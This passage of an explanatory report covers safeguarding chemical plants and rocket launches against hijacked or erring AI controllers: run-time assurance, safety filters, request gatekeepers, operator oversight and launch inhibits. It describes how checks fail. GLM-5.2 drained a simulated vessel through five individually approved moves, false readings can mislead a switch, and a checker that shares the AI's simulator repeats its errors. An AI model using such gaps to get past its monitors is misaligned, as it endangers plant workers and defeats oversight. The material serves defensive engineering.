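Many chemical companies already carry out a process hazard analysis (PHA), in which engineers and operators list what could go wrong at the plant, what would cause it and what would prevent it. In a security PHA review, a method developed at the safety consultancy Kenexis, a team goes back over that list and asks whether someone could cause each scenario through a computer, and whether they could defeat every safeguard the same way. If both answers are yes, the team considers how severe the outcome would be and either adds a safeguard that no one can hack or requires stronger security for the equipment involved.

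Applied to the cooling failure on the stirred reactor, the review might produce the following.

| Item | Could a hijacker cause or defeat it remotely? |
|---|---|
| Cooling valve closes | Yes, through the AI controller or the PLC |
| Alarm and operator | Yes, by falsifying the readings |
| SIS on the control network | Yes |
| SIS on an isolated network, with its key removed | Much harder, but not impossible |
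| Spring-loaded relief valve | No, if any shut-off valves beside it are hand-operated |

This scenario passes because of the relief valve, provided the valve is the right size. A cautious company might still want more protection, since the valve would be the only layer left after a hijack that took over the SIS. Adding a second unhackable layer with a PFD of 0.01, such as a sufficiently reliable hard-wired temperature switch, would bring the figure back down from once in 10,000 years to once in a million years. If the scenario were a furnace filling with unburned fuel, the last row would be missing, and the review would flag the scenario.

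The method costs fairly little because it reuses work the company has already done, but it has the same gaps as that work. For example, T2's second reaction could not have been on its owners' list, and the Louisville plant did not do the hazard reviews its own policies required. US process-safety rules also don't cover many caramel-colouring processes, because they apply to plants based on lists of chemicals and on toxicity and flammability, and sugar is not on any of the lists.

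Teams doing an ordinary PHA also tend to leave out scenarios that need two unrelated faults at once, because these rarely happen by chance. An attacker can cause them deliberately, and an AI can do something similar by accident, as GLM-5.2 did with its five moves in Alhazmi's simulated plant. A review meant to cover hijacks therefore has to consider combinations of valves. With 20 valves there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the team can examine only the most dangerous. The finished document also shows which accidents have the weakest protection, so the company has to guard it as carefully as the controllers.

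Cyber-informed engineering applies the same thinking earlier, while the plant is being designed. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. Before anyone chooses firewalls, designers identify the worst things the equipment could physically do and try to make them impossible. They might ask whether a valve needs remote control, or whether a feed pump needs to be able to run three times faster than the recipe requires. Choosing a smaller pump at that stage costs no more and limits what any future controller can do, including an AI installed later.

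Older plants have fewer such options. The Louisville reactor dated from 1978 and came from a closed plant in California, and enlarging its relief system would have meant replacing the valve, the disk and the discharge pipe. The owner could have done that work when the reactor was installed in 2021, before it held a batch. An owner connecting an AI controller to old equipment can also do such work beforehand, and has good reason to check first whether the relief valve is large enough for the worst the controller could do.

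## Can software keep an AI within safe limits?

A relief valve works regardless of what an AI controller does, but it opens only once the pressure is dangerous. A trip, which shuts the process down automatically, acts earlier but usually ruins the batch. Run-time assurance is meant to act before either. It uses a simple, trusted mechanism to check a complex controller's commands while the plant is running and override the unsafe ones. The check depends only on what a command would do to the plant, so nobody has to work out whether an unsafe command came from a hijacker, a bad instruction or poor training.

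### A capable controller with a simple one in reserve

The classic form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. On the stirred reactor, an AI might adjust the cooling to shorten each batch, while the simple controller can only stop the feed and fully open the cooling valve. The switch transfers control from the AI to the simple controller when it detects that the reactor is getting too close to a limit.

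Simplex was designed for trying out new factory software safely, not for AI. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve the yield. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last change to the PLC code had brought the whole process down. To demonstrate Simplex, Sha and his colleagues built a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum and invited audiences to put bugs in its control software. They report that the audiences' changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

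The design has changed little since. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for vehicles and robots that use large language models, and argues against trying to make the model itself the trusted part.

Run-time assurance has already saved lives in aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with this case, in which the untrusted controller was the human pilot.

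The switch needs trustworthy measurements. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation system must not be able to make the F-16 roll upside down and pull into the ground, so the aircraft tests the equipment the system relies on.

The backup also has to recover the plant from whatever state the AI has left it in. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are allowed from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A reactor at normal pressure may likewise be allowed but unsafe if it holds a lot of unreacted material and its cooling valve is already fully open.

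Finally, the AI must have no way to alter the switch. If both run on the same computer, an intruder there may be able to rewrite both. In Sha and colleagues' design, a safety unit handles all communication between the untrusted software and everything outside it, so the unit can cut that software off. A version with three computers could withstand an attacker with full administrative rights on one of them, because the other two would vote to remove that computer from control. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant, which is a reason not to use a second language model as the switch.

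Engineers also have to decide whether the AI gets control back after the switch has acted. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in traditional Simplex the simple controller stays in charge permanently. Some later designs return control to the AI as soon as the danger has passed. That would be risky with a hijacked AI, which could drive the plant to the limit repeatedly. Requiring a person to reset the switch prevents this, but the plant loses the benefit of the AI until someone does.

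### When must the backup take over?

Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 3,000 kPa, it is rising by 20 kPa a minute, and the backup needs five minutes to stop the rise. If the pressure keeps rising at the same rate for those five minutes, it will rise another 100 kPa, so the backup must take over at 2,900 kPa.

Suppose a hijacked AI could raise the pressure by 60 kPa a minute by closing a vent and increasing the feed at the same time. The pressure would rise another 300 kPa before the backup stopped it, so the backup must take over at 2,700 kPa. Engineers have to use this figure even if the AI has never raised the pressure that fast in years of service, because a hijacker would choose the worst command available. If the switch checks the pressure only once a minute, they must allow for another minute's rise, which lowers the figure to 2,640 kPa.

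A margin this wide may leave the AI with nothing to do. Alhazmi's simulated plant has the same 3,000 kPa limit and normally runs at about 2,705 kPa. If its pressure could rise as fast as in this example, a switch at 2,700 kPa would permanently prevent the AI from controlling the plant. Engineers can narrow the margin by restricting the AI's commands. If the control system limits how quickly the AI can change the feed and the vent, so that the pressure cannot rise by more than 20 kPa a minute, the switching point goes back up to 2,900 kPa. The restriction must be enforced somewhere the hijacker can't remove it.

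A switch that acts too early interferes with normal operation, and people may turn it off. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Plant operators might also turn off a checker that keeps interrupting production.

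### Changing a command instead of rejecting it

A Simplex switch hands over control completely. A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and changes its commands just enough to keep them safe. Many filters use a barrier condition, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as a rule that the next state should not reduce the safety margin too quickly. One common version is

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *g*) × *h*(now),

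where *h* is the distance to the limit and *g* is a number between 0 and 1.

At 2,800 kPa, *h* is 200 kPa. With *g* = 0.2, the next *h* must be at least 160 kPa, so the pressure may rise by at most 40 kPa in one step. If the AI proposes a feed increase that would raise the pressure by 70 kPa, the filter replaces that command with the nearest one that raises it by no more than 40 kPa. If the AI always raises the pressure as much as the filter permits, the next step allows 32 kPa and the one after about 26 kPa. After ten steps the pressure is still about 21 kPa below the limit, and it never reaches it.

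A small *g* slows the AI down while it is still far from the limit, whereas with a large *g* the correction starts later but is more abrupt.

The condition is useful only if some available command satisfies it. If the pressure will rise by 50 kPa even with the feed closed and the vent fully open, no command can hold the rise to 40 kPa. T2's vent valve was likewise already at its limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller behind the filter.

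A filter also enforces only the limits that engineers have written into it. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested filtered controllers on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It reports that on six tasks, one filtered controller never broke a limit the filter covered, but it did break limits on speed and angle that the filter did not cover. A chemical plant has many more limits than a cart, and engineers have to think of each one.

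*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a filter for industrial use needs a predictable computing time and settings that engineers can understand. The paper presents a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but its proof of safety applies only to the exact version.

### How plants apply the idea

The simplest industrial form of software limit is a set of fixed bounds on each setpoint: how high it can go, how far it can move at once and how soon it can move again. In Alhazmi's tests, such rules accounted for 51 of the checker's 53 rejections, and the six-hour simulation accounted for the other two. Not all 51 rejected proposals were necessarily dangerous, since some were only slightly too large. But fixed bounds need little computation, and a maximum setpoint still applies when every sensor reading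 is false.

Simulating an AI's proposed action before carrying it out can catch problems that fixed rules miss. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation with a "symbolic" check, which tests the proposal against a description of the plant. A symbolic check can confirm almost instantly that a valve exists and that the plant is allowed to move from one operating mode to another. Simulation takes longer, which leaves the AI fewer chances to revise its proposal, but it can detect problems that a symbolic check cannot, such as a temperature target that is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum. For slow changes, the tutorial also recommends comparing the plant's actual behaviour with the forecast while the action is under way.

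These checks need a secure place in the network. Operators can push data out of the control network, as CISA prefers, and use one-way transfer to business networks, but an AI outside the control network that changes setpoints still needs a way to send its proposals back.

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has a design for this return path called Verification of Request. Data leaves the control system through a one-way channel. Outside software can only submit requests, which a gatekeeper on the control system's side checks before passing them to the controllers. The gatekeeper blocks only what its rules forbid. If its rule for the stirred reactor is to accept any setpoint up to 95°C, a hijacked AI could raise the setpoint to 94°C halfway through a batch that should stay at 90°C.

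CISA also advises companies to decide in advance when a plant should return to conventional control, for example when the AI's output falls below a set standard of performance or safety. A conventional controller can upset the process if it takes over without having been running on current readings. Sha and colleagues dealt with this problem in planned upgrades by letting the new software calculate alongside the old until its output settled. An emergency leaves no time for that, so the conventional controller should already be running in the background with current readings.

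The conventional controller may also be too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

Fallback is easiest when there is a known safe state. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a simulated car could always make itself safe by stopping. The paper reports that a filter that checked whether the car could still stop prevented every violation, while a filter that had to learn what was safe only made violations rarer. A reactor in mid-batch has no equivalent to stopping, so control engineers have proposed "safe parking", which means moving a disturbed process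 to a steady condition where it can wait. Alhazmi suggests handing control to a safe-parking system, or to an operator, when the plant stops behaving as forecast.

### Tests on simulated processes

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate copied the column, ran the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed target and tested the result against nine limits. If the copy broke any limit, the gate blocked the proposed target and kept the last one it had accepted.

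In the first round of tests, the AI model sometimes abandoned the product specification. The gate cut the largest accumulated error in purity from 11.5 to 0.8 at one operating point and from 9.5 to 0.6 at another. Conventional model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the column, had an error of about 0.4. The gate therefore limited the effect of the AI's mistake but didn't correct it. Adding one line to the AI's instructions worked better: the share of runs in which it abandoned the specification fell from six in ten to none.

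A larger round of 250 test cases produced 590 interventions. The gate corrected 318 actively harmful proposals, but 534 of the interventions, including some of those corrections, came from cases where the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit. In such cases the gate could stop a normally behaving column from operating at all. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the product specification, the safety limits and the gate together.

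In its best cases, when it had to reach new targets away from the column's usual operating point, the ungated model's error was about a third of the conventional controller's. When it had to correct ordinary disturbances, its error was about ten times the conventional controller's. Rosenthal recommends leaving routine control to the conventional system and using the gated language model only when the plant needs a new plan. This would also give a hijacker less time to misuse the model.

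A different approach is to decide before installation whether a controller is safe enough to use. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested reinforcement-learning controllers on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman plant. Their method looks for the conditions in which a controller starts to fail, then approves it, rejects it or declines to decide. If it declines, conventional control stays in charge. The method approved or rejected 88.6% of the controllers. Of those it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the test conditions.

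An error rate of 4.4% means about one wrong approval in 23, and the method mathematically guarantees only a rate of 10% or less. Both figures depend on the plant meeting the same mix of conditions as the tests, which were 70% normal and 30% stressful. A hijacker would not pick conditions at random from that mix. The method could therefore help a company reject poor controllers, but it provides little evidence of how an approved one would behave under attack.

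An AI's commands still need checking even if it has been trained to respect limits. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the usual training method keeps total violations per run below a threshold only on average across many runs. A controller could meet that threshold with 99 perfect batches and one that overheats badly.

### What defeats the checks

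False readings can defeat the switch as well as the AI. Suppose an intruder makes the pressure in the earlier example read 100 kPa too low. The switch, which should act at 2,900 kPa, then acts when the true pressure is 3,000 kPa. During the five minutes the backup needs, the pressure rises by 20 kPa a minute and reaches 3,100 kPa.

Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. These checks detect a dead sensor but not false readings that look plausible. A better defence is to give the checker its own sensor, on wiring that the AI's computer cannot reach. Recent experiments provide little evidence about such false readings. Jang and colleagues, for example, added noise, delays and drift but no readings designed to deceive.

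An inaccurate model of the plant can also use up the margin. Suppose the safety filter starts with a margin of 200 kPa, but the pressure rises by 10 kPa more at each step than the filter predicts. If the AI keeps raising the pressure as fast as the filter allows, the margin shrinks to 150 kPa, then 110 kPa, and the pressure passes the limit on the eighth step.

Engineers who know the largest possible error can build it into the rule, and Wabersich and colleagues' guarantee depends on such a bound. In this example, they would require the predicted margin to be 10 kPa larger. Within 50 kPa of the limit, the filter would then accept only commands predicted to lower the pressure. The plant becomes safer but loses some of its working range. Such an allowance would not have covered T2's second reaction, because nobody knew the reaction existed.

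A checker can also hand control to operators when the forecast is poor. In a small pilot, Alhazmi replaced the exact simulator with one that left out the disturbance under way. The language model was then in control for 84.5% of the running time, down from 100%, and operators handled the rest.

Harmful sequences of individually acceptable commands are harder to catch. GLM-5.2, for example, drained a vessel with five approved moves. Rosenthal's gate similarly missed the start of a gradual decline, when each proposal looked harmless by itself, and intervened only later.

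Hobbs and colleagues' account of Simplex suggests a stricter test, in which a forecast must stay within the limits and end in a state from which the backup is known to keep the plant safe. Alhazmi's checker tested only whether the forecast stayed within the limits. Requiring every level to return to its normal range by the end of the forecast might have blocked some of GLM-5.2's moves, but it would also block many harmless ones, because a large plant can take longer than six hours to settle. Alhazmi recommends checking whole sequences of actions and comparing measured levels with earlier forecasts.

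The checker is weakest when it uses the same simulator as the AI, as Alhazmi's did. If the simulator wrongly shows that a risky move is safe and profitable, the AI is likely to find that move, and the checker will approve it. Repeating the check, even on a second computer, would give the same wrong answer.

The nuclear industry has met this problem in its digital controls. According to *GURU* (2026), experience there shows that the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the stirred reactor, the checker could ignore the AI's simulator and compare the heat the unreacted material could still release with the most the cooling jacket can remove. This test is cruder, would reject some good commands and would still depend on knowing the chemistry, but it would not repeat the simulator's mistakes.

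## Can operators catch a dangerous command in time?

When software cannot determine whether a command is safe, plants usually rely on the operator in the control room. To stop a hijack, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, doubt the AI or the screen, work out the cause and act while the process can still be brought under control. False readings can slow every one of these steps.

### How long a response takes

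The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, recommends targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. According to exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room*, these targets depend on the time an operator needs to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem, fix it and check that the fix worked. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists a typical target of one or two alarms every ten minutes, which implies five to ten minutes per alarm but doesn't specify how long each step should take. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, also covers allowable response times.

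Real responses can take longer. At the Louisville plant, where nobody had falsified the readings, a technician was still trying to free the stuck vent valve 14 minutes after it closed.

Too many alarms also slow people down. The Institution of Chemical Engineers describes an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says operators may keep up with ten in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple, but that thousands a day are common in the industry. At 2,000 a day, a new alarm arrives every 43 seconds on average.

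An excessive number of alarms contributed to the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 by making the operators' response less effective. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists screens that gave no overview of the process. One control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

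### Believing the screen

No alarm standard specifies how long operators need to realise that an instrument is wrong, and at BP's Texas City refinery three hours were not enough. On 23 March 2005, operators there were restarting a unit with a 170-foot distillation tower. They pumped liquid in for about three hours while little or none came out. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. At 1:04 pm it showed 7.9 feet of liquid and slowly falling, when the true level was 158 feet and rising. The tower overflowed, and 16 minutes after that reading the escaping liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

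The operator at the control board had expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and he took its silence as confirmation. The glass gauge on the tower had been too dirty to read for several years.

He could still have worked out that the tower was filling. At 10:10 am the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The second figure was wrong too, but the difference was still large. The two numbers were on different screens, though, and the control system did not compare them. The CSB notes that the Milford Haven control system did not compare flows in and out either, and that the operators there did not know how to do the calculation themselves.

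The Texas City operator had also worked 29 days in a row and was running three units alone. BP had estimated that this work would fill 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady conditions.

Nobody had tampered with the instruments, but an intruder who falsified readings would be trying to create much the same situation, with a plausible number on the screen, no alarm, and no second gauge showing a different value.

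### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore handles the hardest cases with little practice on easier ones.

Her argument covers several separate problems:

- **Attention.** Nobody can watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so plants need automatic alarms. The operator is then unlikely to notice if the alarms stop working.
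- **Knowledge of the current state.** Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone called in suddenly has had no such preparation.
- **Skill.** Operators lose their touch when they only monitor. On taking over, they may set the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own action caused the swings.
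- **Checking.** If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot reliably check those decisions as they happen.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If deposits build up in the stirred reactor's cooling jacket, the controller opens the cooling valve further and the temperature stays normal. The operator may see nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb.

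Experiments support the limit on attention, but the evidence for skill loss is weaker. Bainbridge relied on studies that compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, rather than testing the same people before and after automation. CISA also lists the loss of manual skills as a risk of AI, but gives no measurements. Yokkaichi would be a good place to test for skill loss, because anyone hired there since 2022 has had little need to set the two valves by hand. A timed exercise with the AI switched off would show how much of the skill remains.

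Texas City does not fit the skill-loss argument well. The board operator had six years' experience and had handled four startups in the previous five years. But through practice, the crews had also picked up a dangerous habit of letting the liquid rise above the range of the level instrument. This happened in 15 of the unit's last 19 startups, including the fatal one, and managers had not investigated.

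### Experiments with AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. The first group had no special support. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

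Each volunteer dealt with three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank. The third affected the reactor's cooling and set off an alarm flood, and for 18 minutes the volunteer had to keep the reactor from overheating. The table compares the group that had the AI adviser with the group that had everything except the adviser.

| Fault | Reaction time with AI | Recovery time with AI | Error rate with AI |
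|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Main nitrogen supply to the tank fails | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Reactor cooling control fails, with an alarm flood | No significant difference | Not measured | No significant difference |

The AI therefore helped most with the easier faults. Its effect on errors remains uncertain because, with 21 people in each group, the comparison would usually detect only a large change, such as a fall in the error rate from 50% to about 12%.

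Filtering the alarms did reduce errors during the flood (*p* = 0.034; a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if filtering had no effect). The evidence is modest because this was one of 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance.

None of the four groups received deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show how many people would obey a hijacked adviser. People who act sooner on good advice may also act sooner on bad advice. Distrust can also harm performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

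### Approval, veto or exceptions

Plant operators can oversee an AI in three main ways: they can approve each command before it takes effect, supervise the AI and veto commands, or step in only when an alarm or a software check alerts them.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Hazards that move too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | The command does not take effect | Those that need a correction before anyone can review it |
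| Supervising with a veto | The command takes effect | Those beyond recovery in less than about 5 to 10 minutes |
| Called only on exceptions | The AI carries on unless something else stops it | Those beyond recovery in less than about 15 to 30 minutes |

The times are rough estimates. The range for a veto is based on the alarm targets, and the range for exceptions is based on how long Bainbridge says operators took to get a feel for the process. Both ranges assume accurate readings.

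Requiring an operator's approval for each command gives the most protection against a hijacked AI, because an inattentive operator blocks a bad command by not answering. ENEOS Materials began with this arrangement at Yokkaichi. Approval becomes tedious when there are many commands. Alhazmi's software called on its language model up to 12 times in 48 hours, few enough for an operator to study each proposal carefully. Rosenthal's model set new targets every five minutes, or 144 times in a 12-hour shift. An operator who finds nearly all of them sound may start approving them without reading. Approval also fails if each command looks harmless, as GLM-5.2's five did, or if an intruder sends commands straight to the PLC.

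An operator with a veto has to notice the problem unprompted, and a false reading may hide it. The veto is more useful if the plant displays each large change for ten minutes before carrying it out, but production suffers when the change is urgent.

Calling operators in only for exceptions saves the most labour but leaves them least prepared to step in. Exceptions may also be frequent. In Alhazmi's pilot of a cautious gate, operators had to run the plant more than half the time.

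Operators at T2 Laboratories had about ten minutes' warning. A supervising operator who already understood the problem might have had time to act, but someone called in without that knowledge probably would not. GLM-5.2 made its first unnecessary move more than 12 hours before the simulated plant tripped, so an operator who recognised the danger would have had enough time under any of the three arrangements. T2's second reaction raised the pressure too fast for an operator to respond under any of them. Bainbridge says a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

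### Operators cause accidents too

People make dangerous mistakes and, unlike an AI, get tired after 29 days of work. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that BP, in its own investigation of the Texas City explosion, named its staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor.

Simple automation might have prevented that accident. The startup procedure required operators to put the tower's drain valve on automatic control, set to hold the level at 50% of the instrument's range, but they kept it shut by hand. The instrument was faulty, but its reading was between 78% and 97% in the hours before the explosion. Because this was above 50%, an automatic controller would probably have opened the valve and let liquid out.

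The CSB accepts that the operators did not follow the procedure but blames the conditions they worked in. The level often swung sharply during startups, and a low level could damage the furnace, so crews had learned to keep the tower too full. Managers had not corrected the problem or updated the procedure.

The case is a good argument for letting a conventional controller do a well-defined job, but a weaker one for giving a learned model authority over several parts of a plant. Bainbridge also points out that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, so automation may replace some operators' mistakes with designers' mistakes. An automatic controller will also adjust a valve to reach a hijacker's setpoint just as it would to reach the correct one.

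### Keeping a veto real

Operators can overrule a false reading on a screen only if they have another source to check. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the main displays directly to the instruments and use software displays for the detail. A clean gauge would have given operators at Texas City such a check. These instruments need maintenance, though, and BP's supervisors had put off repairing the level instrument until after the startup because they thought there was too little time. Screens should also show how much material is entering and leaving, as HSE recommended after Milford Haven.

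Drills without the AI help operators keep their skills in use. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. She warns against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A scheduled drill avoids this problem. Since no simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. For a hijack, operators could practise comparing the screen with an independent gauge and making the reactor safe before they know the cause.

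Reducing alarms gives operators more time for the ones that matter. The targets Emerson lists include keeping alarm floods to less than 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. AI can make these targets harder to meet, since CISA warns that false alarms from AI may distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Any software that filters alarms should run separately from the AI controller, so that an intruder who takes over the controller cannot silence the alarms.

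These measures need enough rested staff. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the industry adopted a fatigue standard after Texas City, with limits on working hours and consecutive days. But in March 2025, US process-safety rules still did not require a safety review before a company cut staff. A company that installs an AI to save labour can do that review voluntarily. More training or rules won't necessarily make up for missing people. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

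Finally, operators need authority to shut down without being punished for a false alarm. At Texas City, crews kept the tower too full partly because a low level could shut down the furnace and halt the startup. An operator who expects blame for a lost batch has a similar reason to wait for more evidence. A plant could set a rule in advance that if two independent readings disagree and nobody can explain why within five minutes, the operator starts the shutdown without asking permission. If a reactor is mid-batch, the shutdown has to keep the emergency cooling running.

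## What prevents an unauthorised or runaway rocket launch?

Launch sites try to ensure that no single fault, person or computer can start a rocket's engines. Separate equipment ends the flight if the rocket takes off and goes off course.

The United States publishes its rules for both stages. Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022) applies to the Space Force's launch ranges in Florida and California. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020).

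### Breaks in the firing circuit

An inhibit is a physical or electrical break that someone must remove before a hazardous action such as ignition can happen. An open relay in the wire to an igniter is one example. Space Systems Command generally requires three inhibits where a failure could be catastrophic, two where it could be critical and one where it would be marginal. The circuits that ignite solid rocket motors usually need at least three, so two can fail without lighting the motor.

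Under the manual, only electrical or mechanical hardware counts as an inhibit. Software that blocks ignition before the countdown reaches zero doesn't count, however well engineers have tested it. An operator's switch doesn't count either, because the manual treats it as a way of controlling an inhibit.

To count as separate inhibits, devices must also interrupt the firing line itself. The manual gives the example of two relays in a control circuit that together close one relay in the firing line. This counts as one inhibit because only one relay interrupts the firing current. Two relays in the firing line don't count as two inhibits either if a single command closes both.

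If each of three relays has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck closed, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are stuck is one in a billion. But if one command closes all three, and the computer has a one in 10,000 chance of sending it by mistake, an accidental ignition is about 100,000 times more likely.

The manual also sets rules for the software that operates the inhibits. No single software fault may start a hazardous operation, and no two faults together may cause a catastrophic accident. The patterns of ones and zeros that stand for "safe" and "armed" in the computer's memory must differ enough that an error in one or two bits can't turn "safe" into "armed". The patterns 0110 and 1001 would qualify, since they differ in all four bits.

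These rules work well against random faults but less well against a hijacker who controls the launch computer, because that person can send three separate commands almost as easily as one and can write the correct pattern for "armed". The strongest protection against a hijacked computer is a physical break in the circuit that no computer can close.

### A barrier locked by hand

A solid rocket motor is ignited by a small, electrically fired charge that sets off a chain of others. A safe-and-arm device puts a mechanical barrier in that chain. In the safe position, it also disconnects the firing wires and short-circuits the small charge. If that charge fires anyway, the barrier has to contain it. A rotating barrier turns 90 degrees from safe to armed, and it must still block the explosion at 50 degrees from safe.

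A safing pin with a red streamer locks the barrier in place. Workers can use the pin to make the device safe by hand, but they cannot arm it by hand. They also cannot pull the pin out while the arming circuit is on, so they cannot release a device that has already received a computer's command to arm. Pulling the pin at other times leaves the device safe until a separate command arms it.

While the pin is in, a hijacked computer cannot move the barrier, even if it sends the arming command repeatedly. But the pad crew has to remove the pin before launch, and the remaining inhibits must then be remotely operable. The rocket is therefore most exposed to a hijack late in the countdown. The pad crew has normally left by then, so an unauthorised ignition would mainly threaten the rocket, any astronauts on board and people under its flight path.

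An accident at the Soviet launch site at Baikonur on 24 October 1960 shows what can happen when crews remove inhibits too early. Technicians were working around a fuelled R-16 missile about half an hour before a test launch. The missile's sequencer was in the wrong position, and resetting it sent a stray signal to the second-stage engine. That signal was enough to start the engine because the crew had already connected the missile's batteries and the membranes that held back the propellants had already burst. The engine's flame burned into the full tanks below. At least 54 people died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting near the missile. Many estimates of the death toll are higher.

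At Baikonur, the sequencer started the engine without any hijack. The inhibits should have stopped it, but the crew had removed them while people were still at work. Space Systems Command's manual allows a pad to be open for normal work only if certain manual safety devices are in place.

### Who can stop the countdown

Under Part 450, the launch operator must name a mission director, who gives final approval to proceed, and a safety official with direct access to the director. The director must ensure that every concern the safety official raises is addressed. The operator must also define in advance who may order a hold, give the "go" or abort, and those people must have direct access to live safety data. It also needs rules on shift lengths, consecutive working days and rest before the countdown, a kind of protection that the overworked refinery worker at Texas City did not have.

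The Space Force ranges add a pad safety console, where a safety officer watches the rocket's inhibits, tank pressures and safe-and-arm devices. The console must show the actual state of the equipment, not just the command sent to it. This guards against errors like the one at Milford Haven, where a shut valve appeared open. The console has a switch that disables the ignition line, and in Florida it also has a "holdfire" switch that can stop the launch sequencer until liftoff. The console cannot send a destruct command, so a mistake or an intruder there can stop a launch but not blow up the rocket.

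To start a hazardous function, an operator has to take at least two separate actions, such as lifting a cover and then flipping a switch. One person may do both, whereas nuclear missile crews have to act together. The rule therefore prevents accidental activation but gives little protection if false readings or a hijacked AI adviser mislead the operator.

People are too slow to diagnose a fault in the last seconds before liftoff, so most fault checks at that point are automatic. Space Systems Command requires computers to test their safety circuits, inhibits, interlocks and memory before a hazardous operation begins. A computer that detects bad data, a timing error or a corrupted message must alert the operators and stay in or return to a stable state, which in a countdown usually means a hold.

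A hold may make the rocket miss its launch window, and the crew may have to drain the tanks. But a hold is usually far less harmful than an accident, so launch engineers can set automatic checks to stop the countdown at the first sign of trouble.

### A test that lifted off

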